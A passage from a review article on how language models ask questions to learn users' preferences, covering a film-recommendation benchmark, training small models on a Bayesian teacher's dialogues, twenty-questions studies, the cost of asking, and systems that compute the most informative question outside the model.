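Stated weights are most useful for a new user in a domain where nobody has collected choices yet. But on London travel, electric cars and beer, the uninformed prior caught up in accuracy after a single observed choice. On Swiss travel, US cars and credit cards, the stated prior stayed ahead by 2 to 4 points.

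Asking for trade-offs in money also seems safer than asking for bare weights. *Agentic-Priors* compared its method with AutoElicit, which asks a model for the weights themselves. AutoElicit did better on Swiss travel, but on electric cars and beer its priors, based on the task alone, were less accurate than the uninformed one. The two methods differ in other ways, so the units may not explain the whole gap. Even when asked for amounts of money, one older model, Gemma 3 12B, gave such implausibly large ones that its priors had a worse log-loss than the uninformed one on two of the three datasets where the researchers tried it.

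Stated weights are most misleading when a system treats them as final. A plausible value for an hour of travel time may describe the average traveller rather than this user, and a developer can't tell which from the number alone. The developer can check by removing the user's description from the prompt, as Jovine and colleagues did, and seeing whether the weights change.

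## Can a model discover hidden weights through its own questions?

Neither the flight task nor the tests of stated weights let the model choose what to ask. *Multi-Turn Puzzles* (Badola, Simon and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of five games from Google DeepMind and Google Research, includes a game in which the model questions a simulated user about films and then recommends one. The model has to ask, track the answers and decide within a single task.

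### The film task

The simulated user has a hidden weight on each of eight features of a film and scores films by linear utility. The model gets a table of 20 films the user has seen, with the value of every feature, and may ask ten pairwise questions of the form "Would you prefer watching A over B?" The user answers yes, no or no preference, always in line with the weights. The model then gets 40 new films and recommends one of them. The prompt states that the user's preferences are linear and consistent, so the model only has to find the weights.

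In the released episodes, each of the eight weights takes one of ten values from 0 to 0.9, which makes 100 million possible users. Ten yes-or-no answers can sort them into at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 groups, with nearly 100,000 users in the average group, so no questioning strategy could identify every user's weights exactly. But the model only has to find the best of 40 films, and many sets of weights give the same best film.

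The score depends on where the recommended film comes in the user's own order of the 40:

score = 100 × (1 − (rank − 1)/39)

The user's favourite film scores 100, the third-best scores 94.9, and random picks average 50. There are 1,000 episodes. The values below come from the benchmark's summary chart, as quoted in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (Li, Chang and Garcia, 2026). The last column converts each score back into an average rank.

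| | Score | Average rank out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.3 | 7.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.0 | 8.0 |
| GPT-4o | 62.4 | 15.7 |

All three models learned something about the user, though GPT-4o's choices were not far above random.

### Which questions reveal a weight?

Badola and colleagues compared dialogues from Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, the cheapest model they tested. Flash-Lite opened one dialogue by comparing the first two films in the table. Later, to test how much the user cared about soundtracks, it asked about two films that both scored high on that feature. It also drew firm conclusions about one feature from films that differed in several. By its last question, it had already settled on an answer and seemed to be asking only because the task required ten questions.

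The soundtrack question fails because a feature that both films share cancels out. Three invented pairs show what an answer can reveal. Each row gives the first film's feature values minus the second's, and unlisted features are equal.

| Difference between the films | The user prefers the first film if |
|---|---|
| Humour −0.4, action +0.5 | 0.5 × action weight is more than 0.4 × humour weight |
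| Soundtrack +0.8 | the soundtrack weight is above 0 |
| Soundtrack +0.6, humour −0.3 | the soundtrack weight is more than half the humour weight |

If a model asks a user to choose between two films with equally good soundtracks, the answer reveals nothing about the soundtrack weight. A pair that differs only in soundtrack is almost as uninformative, since no weight in this task is negative and nearly every user will choose the film with the better soundtrack. If one film has a better soundtrack but less humour, the choice reveals something about how much the soundtrack matters to the user relative to humour.

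Gemini 2.5 Pro usually chose films that differed mainly in the features it was exploring. It considered several features at once, built on earlier answers, and revisited a conclusion when a new answer contradicted it. Badola and colleagues did not count how often either model did these things, so the comparison illustrates the difference between good and bad questions but does not measure it.

### What happens when one model asks and another decides?

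To see whether asking the ten questions or making the recommendation mattered more, Badola and colleagues split the two tasks between Gemini 2.5 Pro and the weaker Gemini 2.0 Flash. The score was 75.2 when Pro asked the questions and Flash made the recommendation, and 75.7 when they switched roles.

They describe the second result as a 13% gain over Flash working alone, which puts Flash's own score at about 75.7/1.13 = 67.0. That completes the table:

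| | Flash recommends | Pro recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Flash asks | about 67 | 75.7 |
| Pro asks | 75.2 | 84.3 |

In the table, using Pro instead of Flash to ask the questions helps about as much as using Pro to make the recommendation. The first change adds between 8 and 9 points, whichever model recommends, and the second adds about 9, whichever model asked the questions. Badola and colleagues conclude that the result shows how important the final reasoning step is, because a capable model can make up for weaker questions. The table supports that, but it gives equal support to the conclusion that good questions can make up for a weaker final step.

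The swap only partly separates asking from deciding, however. Whichever model takes the last turn has to infer the weights from the ten answers before it can apply them, so that turn includes most of the tracking. Choosing a good fifth question also requires some idea of what the first four answers showed. And if the second model could read the first one's reasoning as well as its questions, it may have adopted some of the first model's conclusions. In the experiment, Pro was better at both stages by similar amounts, but the results don't show whether Flash misjudged the weights or had reasonable weights and added up the utilities wrongly.

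### Training a small model on a Bayesian program's conversations

Li, Chang and Garcia tried to teach both stages to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024. Their method resembles the Bayesian teaching in the flight task, except that the teacher also asks the questions. The teacher is an ordinary program that doesn't use a language model. It keeps an estimate of the eight weights, asks about the pair of films with the highest expected information gain, and updates its estimate with the Bradley–Terry model. It then recommends the film with the highest utility under its average weights.

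Like OPEN, the teacher keeps a separate bell curve for each weight and does not track how the weights vary together. For comparison, the researchers ran a slower program that does track this, because it holds 200,000 guesses, each covering all the weights. Its inference is close to exact.

The teacher played 3,600 training episodes with users and films that were not in the benchmark. Li, Chang and Garcia then fine-tuned two versions of Llama to reproduce the teacher's side of the conversations. The first version learned only the questions and the final recommendation. The second also learned to write down the teacher's current weights before every question. These weights all start at 0.45, the middle of the range, for the eight features. In one training conversation, the user's first answer moved the last two weights to 0.59 and 0.32 and changed the others only slightly. Before recommending,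 the second version writes its final weights and the utility of each of the 40 films, then recommends the film with the highest utility.

| | Score | Best film found |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, untrained | 50.4 | 3.2% |
| Llama, trained without written weights | 60.4 | 8.5% |
| Llama, trained with written weights | 90.0 | 34.5% |
| The Bayesian teacher | 92.9 | 41.0% |
| The near-exact program | 96.5 | 56.2% |
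| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.3 | not reported |

Even the near-exact program missed the best film in 44% of episodes, because ten answers leave a lot of uncertainty about the hidden weights. Its mistakes were small, though, and its recommendations ranked between second and third on average.

The untrained score is a poor baseline because every question that untrained Llama asked was in the wrong format, so it received no information and picked a film more or less at random. A fairer comparison might be the much larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which Li, Chang and Garcia ran on the training episodes with software that allowed only valid questions. It scored about 59, still close to random and far below the trained 8B model, so the trained model learned more than the question format.

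The comparison with Gemini 2.5 Pro is less controlled. Gemini had no special training for this task, while Llama had learned from thousands of users of this kind. The two models also worked under different prompts, and Li, Chang and Garcia call the comparison indicative. The result shows that a small model can learn to do this task well, but not that it is a better interviewer in general.

### Why did writing the weights down help so much?

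With the same model, teacher and test episodes, written weights raised the share of best films found from 8.5% to 34.5%. To find out why, Li, Chang and Garcia ran a swap of their own on the version that did not write its weights. They gave it the teacher's questions and answers in place of its own, or kept its questions and let the near-exact program recommend the film. These are the percentages of episodes in which each combination found the best film:

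| | Llama recommends | Near-exact program recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Llama's own questions | 8.5% | 30.5% |
| The teacher's questions | 8.5% | 47.3% |

Better questions made no difference when this version of Llama made the recommendation, because it could not use good answers. Its own questions had drawn out enough information to find the best film 30.5% of the time, but it did not use most of that information. In the Gemini swap, better questions and a better final step helped about equally, as Flash could already make some use of good answers. Which ability limits performance therefore depends on the model.

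Another check suggests that the versions of Llama trained without written weights reacted to the feature values but didn't add them up properly. On 200 episodes, the researchers shuffled the feature values among the 40 new films but left the titles in place. A model that calculates utilities should then choose the title that received the winning features. These versions did so in only 4% to 22% of episodes, and in most cases they switched to a third film.

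The format partly caused this failure. The version without written weights had to estimate eight weights from ten answers, calculate 40 utilities and recommend the option with the largest, all without writing any intermediate steps. In the news experiment, GPT-4 similarly had to guess a reader's choice without showing any working. The benchmark's own prompt tells models to reason about the user's preferences before they answer, so this limitation doesn't apply to Gemini's score of 84.3.

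Once Llama had written the numbers down, it recommended the film with the highest written utility in 97.6% of episodes. The model can consult the written weights later in the conversation, and a developer can use them to tell whether a bad recommendation came from bad weights or bad arithmetic. In this version, the cause was nearly always bad weights.

### Can the weights be wrong and the film right?

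The weights Llama wrote down were not very accurate. Li, Chang and Garcia measured the distance between two sets of weights as the square root of the sum of the squared differences. A model that learned nothing and left all eight weights at 0.45 would typically be about 0.8 from the true weights. After ten questions, Llama's written weights were 0.63 away. The near-exact program would have reached 0.59 from the same questions and answers.

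So Llama tracked the weights almost as well as its questions allowed. Most of the remaining error arose because its questions didn't draw out enough information to determine the weights. A modest improvement in the weights was enough to improve the recommendations a lot, since the same film can rank first under many sets of weights. A high score on recommendations is therefore weaker evidence of accurate weights than it seems.

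The gap between the two abilities is larger in *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM Agents* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which uses an altered version of the film task. In one test, the model asks its pairwise questions and then states the weights. In the other, it picks a film the user hasn't seen and gets credit only for the correct film. The stated weights pass if their cosine similarity to the true ones is above 0.88. This measure compares the proportions between weights, ignoring their overall size, and equals 1 when the proportions match exactly.

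| | Weights pass | Correct film |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.7% | 83.0% |
| o3-mini | 44.7% | 83.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 23.7% | 27.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained by reward | 59.0% | 14.7% |
| The same, with failing conversations cut short | 62.0% | 55.7% |

Gemini usually picked the right film but seldom stated the right weights. Training Qwen with rewards for success greatly improved its stated weights but made its choice of films worse. Zou and colleagues reversed this decline by ending a training conversation once the model's estimate had moved away from the true weights twice in a row. Without this cutoff, a long run of useless questions can make the good questions before it look like mistakes, so training discourages them.

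Zou and colleagues attribute the weak results of Gemini and o3-mini on weights to the difficulty of searching an unlimited range of possibilities. But both models did well on the films, which depend on the same kind of hidden weights. Gemini may have had a usable sense of the user's preferences but been unable to turn it into eight accurate weights, or it may have chosen by comparing films directly. In the original task, eight equal weights have an average cosine similarity of 0.85 to the true ones, so if the altered task uses similar users, a model that had learned nothing would sometimes reach the pass mark with equal weights. That makes Gemini's score below untrained Qwen's less surprising. The film scores cannot be compared with those on the original benchmark, because the altered task has five questions and a different way of scoring.

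### The questions Llama kept repeating

Even with written weights, an average of three of Llama's ten questions were about a pair of films it had already asked about. Since this user always gives the same answer for a given pair, each repeat wasted a turn.

Llama's repeated questions came partly from its teacher. The teacher's Bradley–Terry model assumes that people sometimes answer inconsistently, which makes asking again worthwhile under the model, and 6% of the teacher's questions were repeats. Llama repeated questions much more often. When Li, Chang and Garcia trained Llama on the near-exact program instead, only 4% of its questions were repeats, its score rose to 93.1, and it found the best film 40.9% of the time.

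The written record may also be insufficient for choosing questions, because it contains the teacher's average for each weight but not the teacher's uncertainty about it. The average is enough to recommend a film, but choosing a question also requires information about which weights are still uncertain. A weight of 0.45 could mean that several answers support that value or that no question has covered that feature yet.

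Choosing questions well improved the recommendations. When the near-exact program made the recommendation, it found the best film in 41.3% of episodes after random questions, 47.3% after the teacher's questions and 57.1% after its own. After questions from the version of Llama without written weights, it found the best film in only 30.5% of episodes, fewer than after random questions. Half of that version's questions were repeats.

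But the benchmark's score barely reflects this. The teacher's program scored 91.0 when it asked random questions and 92.9 when it chose them by expected information gain. The Llama that learned from the random questions is an even more extreme case. With no pattern to copy, it asked about only two different pairs in a typical conversation and repeated them for the rest of its turns. It still wrote down weights, added up utilities and scored 79.2, well above GPT-4o's 62.4 and not far below Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 82.0. But it found the best film only 17.6% of the time, so how often a model finds the best film is a better measure of how much it learned from its questions.

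### How general is the skill?

Li, Chang and Garcia trained each version of Llama once, so they can't say how much the results would vary between training runs. Their one check was accidental and came from another game in the benchmark, in which the model guesses a secret word. Two training runs on identical conversations gave similar results when Llama wrote down its working and clearly different results when it didn't. The large gain from written weights is unlikely to be due to chance, since it also appeared on 200 fresh film episodes (32.0% against 10.5%), but smaller differences between versions may be.

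What Llama learned did not carry over to other kinds of problem. A version trained on word guessing and on working out the wiring of hidden logic circuits found the best film in 2.8% of episodes, compared with 2.2% for the untrained model under the same prompts. When asked to choose the most informative of eight candidate questions, it did no better than chance, and even the Llama trained on films did barely better. In the flight experiments, training did carry over to hotels, but booking a hotel there has nearly the same structure as booking a flight. The evidence so far suggests that models learn a procedure for one kind of task, which may also work for very similar tasks.

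The simulated user is also far easier to question than a person. Its preferences never change, and they fit a formula that the model is given in advance. It never misreads a question, and it dislikes nothing. Eight numbers describe each film and cover everything that affects the user's preferences. A model that does well here shows that it can find weights when they exist and every answer follows from them.

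No one seems to have published scores on the original film task for the frontier models of 2026. Li, Chang and Garcia still use an experimental March 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro as the strongest language model with a reported result. The gap between GPT-4o and Gemini in the first table shows how much scores can differ between models released only months apart, so 84.3 is a poor guide to how a current model would do. If a newer model does better, we won't be able to tell from the film score alone whether it asks better questions or makes better use of the answers. Finding out would take another swap experiment, or a version of the task in which the model writes down its weights.

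## Are the questions models ask informative, and do they repeat themselves?

Repeats were easy to count in the film task because every question named two films from a table. In an ordinary conversation, a model can ask anything in any words. The conversation has no list of features from which to calculate expected information gain, and two questions with almost no words in common can draw out the same answer. People who call a model's questions repetitive or uninformative may mean different faults, and each needs its own measurement.

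### What makes a question poor?

Suppose a travel assistant is helping someone book a flight.

| Fault | Example | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact repetition | "What is your budget?", asked twice | Compare the text of the questions |
| Rewording | "What is your budget?", then "How much would you like to spend?" | Compare the meanings of the questions |
| Predictable answer | "Would 7 a.m. suit you?", after the user has ruled out mornings | Estimate how likely each answer is |
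| Irrelevant to the decision | "Morning or evening?", when every available flight leaves in the morning | Check whether any answer would change the recommendation |

Researchers can detect reworded questions by turning each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and comparing the lists. *ConsintBench* (2025), which scores the questionnaires that models write about what consumers want, measures how similar each question is to its closest match among the others and averages the results. If the first two of three questions have a similarity of 0.9, and the third has similarities of 0.3 and 0.2 to them, the score is (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3)/3 = 0.7.

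Questions with similar wording can still both be informative. "Would you pay $20 more for a direct flight?" and "Would you pay $80 more for a direct flight?" differ only in the dollar amount, but asking both is a good way to find out how much the user cares about stops. The 7 a.m. question in the table looks new but is uninformative, because the assistant already has the answer.

An answer may be unpredictable and still be useless. *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents* (De Lima and Yang, 2026) gives the example of a recruiter who could ask whether a candidate would relocate or whether they prefer coffee to tea. Either answer can provide one bit of information, but only the answer about relocating is likely to matter for the job. The news app's bundled question was a milder case, since neither answer could change the next recommendation by itself.

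### Twenty questions in 2023

The early evidence comes from versions of Twenty Questions. *ChatGPT's Information Seeking Strategy* (Bertolazzi, Mazzaccara and colleagues, 2023) gave GPT-3.5 a list of eight candidates, such as four fruits and four weapons, and had another copy of the model answer its questions. If the answers are reliable and all the candidates are equally likely, a question's expected information gain is the entropy of its answer. A question that splits the eight candidates evenly has an expected gain of 1 bit, one that names a single candidate has 0.54 bits, and one with the same answer for all eight has zero.

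A player who always splits the candidates evenly needs 3.5 questions on average, including the final guess. The researchers estimate that a player who names the candidates one by one needs 4. GPT-3.5 needed 7.24, even with the games it lost excluded.

The model's first question was usually close to the best possible, but 39% of its second questions gained no information. Over whole games, about 25% of its questions ruled out no candidates, and 29% came after earlier answers had already identified the object. The 29% figure overstates the waste, because a player who has worked out the answer still has to name it. But these late questions occurred in 57% of the games, averaging 3.7 in each. Even with one final guess allowed per game, about a fifth of all questions were unnecessary.

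These figures depend on GPT-3.5's own judgement of which candidates fitted each answer. When Bertolazzi and colleagues checked 180 questions, the model was right 83% of the time, so some of the "unnecessary" questions may have been reasonable.

Asking GPT-3.5 to list the remaining candidates before each question shortened the games to 6.4 questions. GPT-3.5 also referred less often to candidates it had already ruled out (in 8% of questions, down from 13.5%). But the share of questions that ruled nothing out barely changed (27%, compared with 25% without the list). The list seems to have helped GPT-3.5 keep track of the answers more than choose informative questions.

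None of these measures counts repetition. *Probing the Multi-turn Planning Capabilities of LLMs via 20 Question Games* (Zhang, Lu and Jaitly, 2023) is the usual early source on that. The Apple researchers had models guess everyday things or celebrities without a list of candidates. GPT-4 identified 31% of the things and 50% of the celebrities within twenty questions, while Vicuna 7B, a small open model, identified 9% and 6%.

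In one game, where the answer was a printer, Vicuna asked whether the answer was an object, a material object and a solid object. It then asked twice whether it was an artificial object, and then whether it was man-made. The game contains exact repetition, rewording and questions with predictable answers. According to Zhang and colleagues, weaker models tended to get stuck in such patterns, while stronger ones sometimes broke out of them. They illustrate this with transcripts but don't count the repeats.

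They also had one model ask the questions and the other make the final guess. A win scores 1, minus 0.02 for each question after the fifth, and a loss scores 0. On everyday things, having GPT-4 guess after Vicuna's questions raised the score only from Vicuna's own 0.07 to 0.08. When Vicuna guessed after GPT-4's questions, it scored 0.10, well below GPT-4's own 0.26. Vicuna's questions had revealed little, and Vicuna could use only part of what GPT-4's questions had revealed.

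Fine-tuning on games played by GPT-3.5 helped Vicuna 7B, which then identified 13% of the things and 16% of the celebrities. Zhang and colleagues report that it also repeated itself less. *Learning to Ask Informative Questions* (2024) trained models to prefer questions with a higher expected information gain.

*Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (2025) suggests that a model can write better questions than the ones it chooses. In games with 15 animals and ten questions each, a model wrote five possible questions at a time. Asking the one with the highest estimated information gain worked much better than letting the model choose. This is why systems such as BED-LLM choose questions outside the model.

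### Learning to ask by removing facts

In these games the model knows that it is looking for one object. A person's tastes have no such single answer, so it is harder to say what a good question would be. Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025), in *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, got around this at Google by starting with complete user profiles and taking facts away:

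1. Google's Gemini 2.0 sorts a description of someone's taste in films into fields, such as genres, directors and humour, and orders them from general to specific.
2. Gemini writes questions that would reveal the information in those fields.
3. A program removes the facts step by step, starting with the most specific. At each step, the shortened profile becomes a training input, and the question about the missing fact becomes the correct output.

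For example, one user's profile lists Steven Spielberg, Michael Bay and Ron Howard as favourite directors. When their names are removed, the model has to learn to ask which directors the user enjoys. Once the profile is empty, it has to ask about genres. A model trained this way starts with broad questions and moves on to details. The method is based on image generators that learn to restore pictures after noise is added to them.

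The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 7B on these examples and let it ask a simulated user up to ten questions. They compared the profile it built with the true one using ROUGE and BLEU, which measure how much the wording of two texts overlaps. Fine-tuning raised ROUGE from 0.40 to 0.68 and BLEU from 0.28 to 0.49.

These are large gains, but part of them may come from learning which fields the profiles usually contain. The scores also don't measure whether a fuller profile would lead to better recommendations. A recommender can't learn from a list of favourite directors whether the director matters more to the user than the genre.

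The results also depended on the simulated user. An untuned Gemini in that role left more questions unanswered than a much smaller model trained to find answers in the profile. A good question can therefore look useless if the simulated user fails to answer it.

Both the tuned and the untuned model repeated themselves less when the growing profile included the questions as well as the user's answers, rather than the answers alone. Without its question, an answer of "no preference" is hard to use because the model can't tell which topic to drop. Including the questions improved the tuned model's scores but worsened the untuned model's.

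A model can stop repeating itself without getting better at finding out what someone wants. Montazeralghaem and colleagues explain the drop by saying that the untuned model asked new questions, but not useful ones. This is plausible but doesn't fully explain the drop, because a repeated question reveals nothing, and replacing it with a useless new one should leave the number of facts the same. The small model may have handled the longer input poorly, or the extra text in the profile may have lowered its overlap with the true profile.

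### Rewarding questions that lead to better answers

In *STaR-GATE*, Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024) trained a model on its own most successful questions. They scored each question by how much it helped with the user's request, so questions about irrelevant facts scored low.

The trained model was Mistral 7B. It received a request, such as how to prepare for a job interview, and could ask a simulated user up to three questions. Mixtral played the user from a written persona that Mistral couldn't see. GPT-4, which could see the persona, wrote an ideal response to the request.

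Mistral held ten conversations for each pair of request and persona. The researchers kept the one that made GPT-4's ideal response most probable according to the original Mistral. They then fine-tuned Mistral on its questions from these conversations and on the responses it gave afterwards, and repeated the process with new requests and personas.

To test the result, GPT-4 compared the trained model's final response with the original model's and chose the one that suited the persona better. A win rate of 50% means no improvement.

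| Who plays the user, and who writes the final response | Best win rate |
|---|---|
| Mixtral, as in training; trained model responds | 72% |
| Mistral 7B; trained model responds | 65% |
| Gemma 7B; trained model responds | 62% |
| Mixtral; original model responds to the trained model's questions and answers | 57% |

The last row is the best test of the questions because the original model wrote both of the responses that GPT-4 compared, so only the conversations differed. The figure was 57% after two rounds of training but fell back to 50% after a third. Each figure comes from about 300 comparisons, which gives a standard error of roughly three percentage points, so this is only modest evidence that the questions themselves improved. Andukuri and colleagues suggest that the original model had never learned to use the extra information. If so, the 72% reflects better use of the answers at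 least as much as better questions.

Two further tests support the idea that a model has to learn both to ask questions and to respond. When Mistral was trained only on the questions, its win rate fell because it lost the ability to respond and kept asking. When it was trained on GPT-4's ideal responses instead of its own responses, it made up details about users, because the ideal responses drew on facts the conversation hadn't revealed.

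Some of what the model learned in training was not specific to the user. The researchers also had it question one persona, then measured the probability of a different persona's ideal response given that conversation. This probability also rose with training, though it stayed well below the probability for the persona the model had questioned.

Another reason for caution is that GPT-4 wrote the personas and the ideal responses, and then judged the winners. Its ideal interview advice for one persona begins by mentioning her background as an astrophysicist. As the judge, GPT-4 might favour a response that mentions such details even if the advice is no better. However, the method doesn't seem to need a stronger model to write the ideal responses. When Llama 3 8B played every role except judge, one round of training gave a win rate of 65%, compared with 66% when GPT-4 wrote the ideal responses.

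### Do models avoid asking about what they already know?

Neither training study separates the choice of topic from the wording of the question. In October 2026, De Lima and Yang separated the two by removing the wording. They gave 11 openly available models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, the goal of learning someone's views on controversial topics. At each of 100 steps, a model scored seven statements that the person might agree with, and the simulation "asked" about the one with the highest score. The score was the model's probability of answering "Yes" when asked whether the statement was worth pursuing.

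In 100 steps, Phi-4-mini covered an average of 23 topics and Qwen2.5 14B covered 45, compared with 33 for random choice. Covering more topics isn't necessarily better than exploring fewer in depth, so these figures can't be used to rank the models.

To study repetition, De Lima and Yang looked at statements that closely resembled one the person had already confirmed. They compared the models' scores for these statements with and without a record of the earlier answers. One prompt said that repeated information was less valuable, and a neutral prompt didn't mention repetition.

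| | Prompt discourages repetition: without record → with record | Neutral prompt: without record → with record |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.95 → 0.96 | 0.96 → 0.98 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.63 → 0.74 | 0.94 → 0.95 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.82 → 0.26 | 0.90 → 0.89 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.87 → 0.63 | 0.88 → 0.92 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.93 → 0.71 | 0.95 → 0.96 |

With the neutral prompt, including the record made almost no difference. It showed that the models already had the information, but they still rated it as worth pursuing. When the prompt discouraged repetition, the three larger models in the table lowered their scores, but the two smaller ones didn't. The choices changed accordingly. Qwen2.5 14B selected 21% of such statements without the record and 4% with it, and Llama 3.3 70B went from 22% to 3%. Phi-4-mini selected them more often with the record, rising from 34% to 47%.

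The design has limits. The simulated person confirmed or did not confirm each statement at random. The program removed each statement once the model had chosen it, so exact repetition was impossible. The model also scored statements instead of writing questions. A model that writes its own questions might avoid a repeat because it has just seen the earlier one, or it might fall into a pattern, as Vicuna did.

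### Is repetition a measured finding or an impression?

Researchers have measured repetition in small models. Li, Chang and Garcia counted it in the 8-billion-parameter Llama that they trained on films, and Montazeralghaem and colleagues charted it in the 7-billion-parameter Gemma without defining what counted as a repeat.

There is much less evidence on larger models. Participants in the news experiment complained that GPT-4 repeated itself, but nobody counted how often. The figures for GPT-3.5 measure predictable answers, not repetition, and come from a 2023 model playing a game. None of these studies measures how often the frontier models of 2026 repeat questions in free conversation. Those models can reason at length before each question, which might help them choose better questions, as listing the candidates helped GPT-3.5, or might not.

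A count of repeated questions would also depend on the prompt. In *Value of Information* (2026), the prompt for a twenty-questions game includes a rule against asking the same question twice. De Lima and Yang's results suggest that a model that follows this rule would look less repetitive there than in a chat without it.

Some repeated or uninformative questions are reasonable. *The Efficiency of Question-Asking Strategies in a Real-World Visual Search Task* (2023) found that people ask questions with little expected information gain at certain points in a dialogue, and suggested that these questions help the two players work together. Adults often check an answer they are almost sure of before making a final guess. Repeating a question can also guard against a careless answer. To show that a model repeats itself too much, a researcher would have to compare it with people doing the same task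 or show that its repeated questions led to worse decisions.

### When is a question worth the effort?

Even a new and relevant question takes up the user's time. Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, treat this as a trade-off between asking about a preference and guessing it. In their basic model, a task involves n yes-or-no preferences. The assistant asks about k of them, guesses the rest and gets B wrong. The user's utility is

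U = n − k − B

so answering one question costs as much as one wrong guess.

Suppose an email has ten features, such as whether it opens with a greeting. Half of users are of a type that generally wants all ten, and half are of a type that generally wants none, but each user departs from their type on any given feature with probability 0.1. If the assistant asks nothing, it gets five features wrong on average, so the utility is 5.

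If the assistant asks about one feature, the answer matches the user's preference on any other feature with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Using the same answer for the remaining nine gives an expected 9 × 0.18 = 1.62 mistakes, and a utility of 10 − 1 − 1.62 = 7.38. Asking one question is best here. A second question lowers the utility to 6.56, because if the second answer agrees with the first, the assistant makes the same guesses as before, and if it disagrees, the assistant no longer knows which type is more likely.

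Asking is less useful when people are less predictable. If users depart from their type with probability 0.4, asking one question gives a utility of 4.68, compared with 5 for asking none. Repeating a question is worse still in this model, because it incurs the full penalty for asking and has no benefit.

Asking nothing can also be best on average but bad for a minority. Suppose 90% of users are the type that wants none of the features, with departures again at 0.1. Guessing "none" for everyone gives an average utility of 8.2, compared with 7.38 after one question, but the majority gets 9 and the minority gets 1. An assistant designed to maximize average utility would skip the question and get nearly everything wrong for one user in ten. Models that guess well by relying on what most people want, as several did with cheap flights, could fail a minority in the same way.

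Park and colleagues also tested the idea on 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, counting each person's top two as liked. With a penalty of 0.3 per question, asking about four kinds gave the highest average utility. When the researchers gave more importance to the worst-off users, the best number rose to nine and then to all ten. In the basic model, though, giving those users still more importance eventually makes asking nothing the best choice again.

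The calculation assumes that the assistant knows how common each set of preferences is. The costs of 1 and 0.3 are also assumptions, not measurements from real users. Every question has the same cost, although people may find it more tiring to answer a repeated question than a new one.

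## Does it help to compute the best question outside the model?

Language models seem to be better at writing questions than at choosing between them, as the animal-guessing games with five candidate questions suggested. Several research groups have built systems that divide the work in this way:

1. The language model or the designer lists some hypotheses, such as products the user might want or descriptions of the user's taste.
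2. The language model writes several candidate questions.
3. For each hypothesis and each question, the language model estimates how likely each answer is.
4. A separate program calculates the EIG of each question from these estimates and asks the best one.
5. After the answer, the program raises the probability of the hypotheses that predicted it and lowers or removes the others.

OPEN works similarly but gets its answer probabilities from the Bradley–Terry formula, so it can only ask about the features on its list. The newer systems get these probabilities from a language model, so they can consider almost any question. But if the model's estimates are wrong, the program will choose the wrong question.

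### A choice between two questions

Suppose a film service assumes a new viewer is equally likely to be a drama fan or an action fan, and the language model suggests two yes-or-no questions. In these invented figures, the model overstates how much the two kinds of viewer differ, especially in how often they watch films alone.

| | "Do you usually watch films alone?" | "Would you enjoy a slow three-hour film?" |
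|---|---|---|
| Drama fans who would say yes | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Action fans who would say yes | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| True EIG in bits | 0.03 | 0.19 |
| Model's estimate for drama fans | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Model's estimate for action fans | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| EIG from the model's estimates | 0.71 | 0.40 |

The program asks whether the viewer watches alone, although the question about the slow film is actually more than six times as informative. A yes should raise the probability that the viewer is a drama fan from 0.5 to 0.6, but the program raises it to 0.95 and may then stop asking about drama and action.

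If the model exaggerated every difference to the same degree, the program would usually still pick the better question. Here it picks the wrong one because the model relies on a stereotype for one question and predicts the answers to the other fairly accurately.

### Products, restaurants and recipes

Some systems have the model give a yes or no for each hypothesis instead of a probability. Piriyakulkij, Kuleshov and Ellis (2023), in *Active Preference Inference using Language Models and Probabilistic Reasoning*, did this for online shopping. GPT-4 read the descriptions of ten similar products, such as hair serums, and wrote eight yes-or-no questions. It then judged which answer would fit each product, and a program asked the question that split the remaining products most evenly.

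In 150 shopping tasks, this system did better after three questions than GPT-4 did after four questions it chose itself. Every method used the same rule to pick a product at the end, so the improvement came from the questions. However, GPT-4 also simulated the shopper, so the system was largely predicting GPT-4's answers. A real shopper who disagreed with GPT-4's judgement just once could rule out the product they wanted.

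*Bayesian Optimization with LLM-Based Acquisition Functions for Natural Language Preference Elicitation* (Austin, Korikov and colleagues, 2024) describes PEBOL, a system with a more gradual update. PEBOL gives each item a utility between 0 and 1, with a starting average of 0.5. It picks an item that could be the user's favourite, and GPT-3.5 turns one aspect of it into a question, such as whether the user likes patriotic films. After a yes, a smaller language model estimates how strongly each item's description implies "patriotic". If the estimate for a film is 0.9, the film's average utility rises to (1 + 0.9)/(2 + 1), or 0.63. If the user then says yes to musicals and the film scores 0.2 on that, its average falls to (1 + 0.9 + 0.2)/(2 + 2), or about 0.53.

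Austin and colleagues simulated 100 users, each of whom wanted one of 100 items, and had each system recommend ten items after ten questions. A list scores 1 if the right item comes first, 1/2 if it comes second and so on, and 0 if the item is missing. Random lists would average about 0.03.

| | GPT-3.5 alone | Gemini Pro alone | Best version of PEBOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
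| Films | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Recipes | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.17 |

PEBOL's lead may come more from its record-keeping than from its choice of questions. Always asking about the current favourite worked about as well as one standard rule for balancing favourites against uncertain items. But when the researchers stopped giving GPT-3.5 the list of aspects it had already used, the restaurant score fell from 0.27 to 0.16, slightly below Gemini's.

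### How BED-LLM chooses a question

Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, built a system that needs no fixed list of hypotheses and allows for uncertain answers. They tested it first on twenty questions, where it works as follows:

1. The language model writes a varied batch of hypotheses that fit the conversation so far. The system aims for at least 15.
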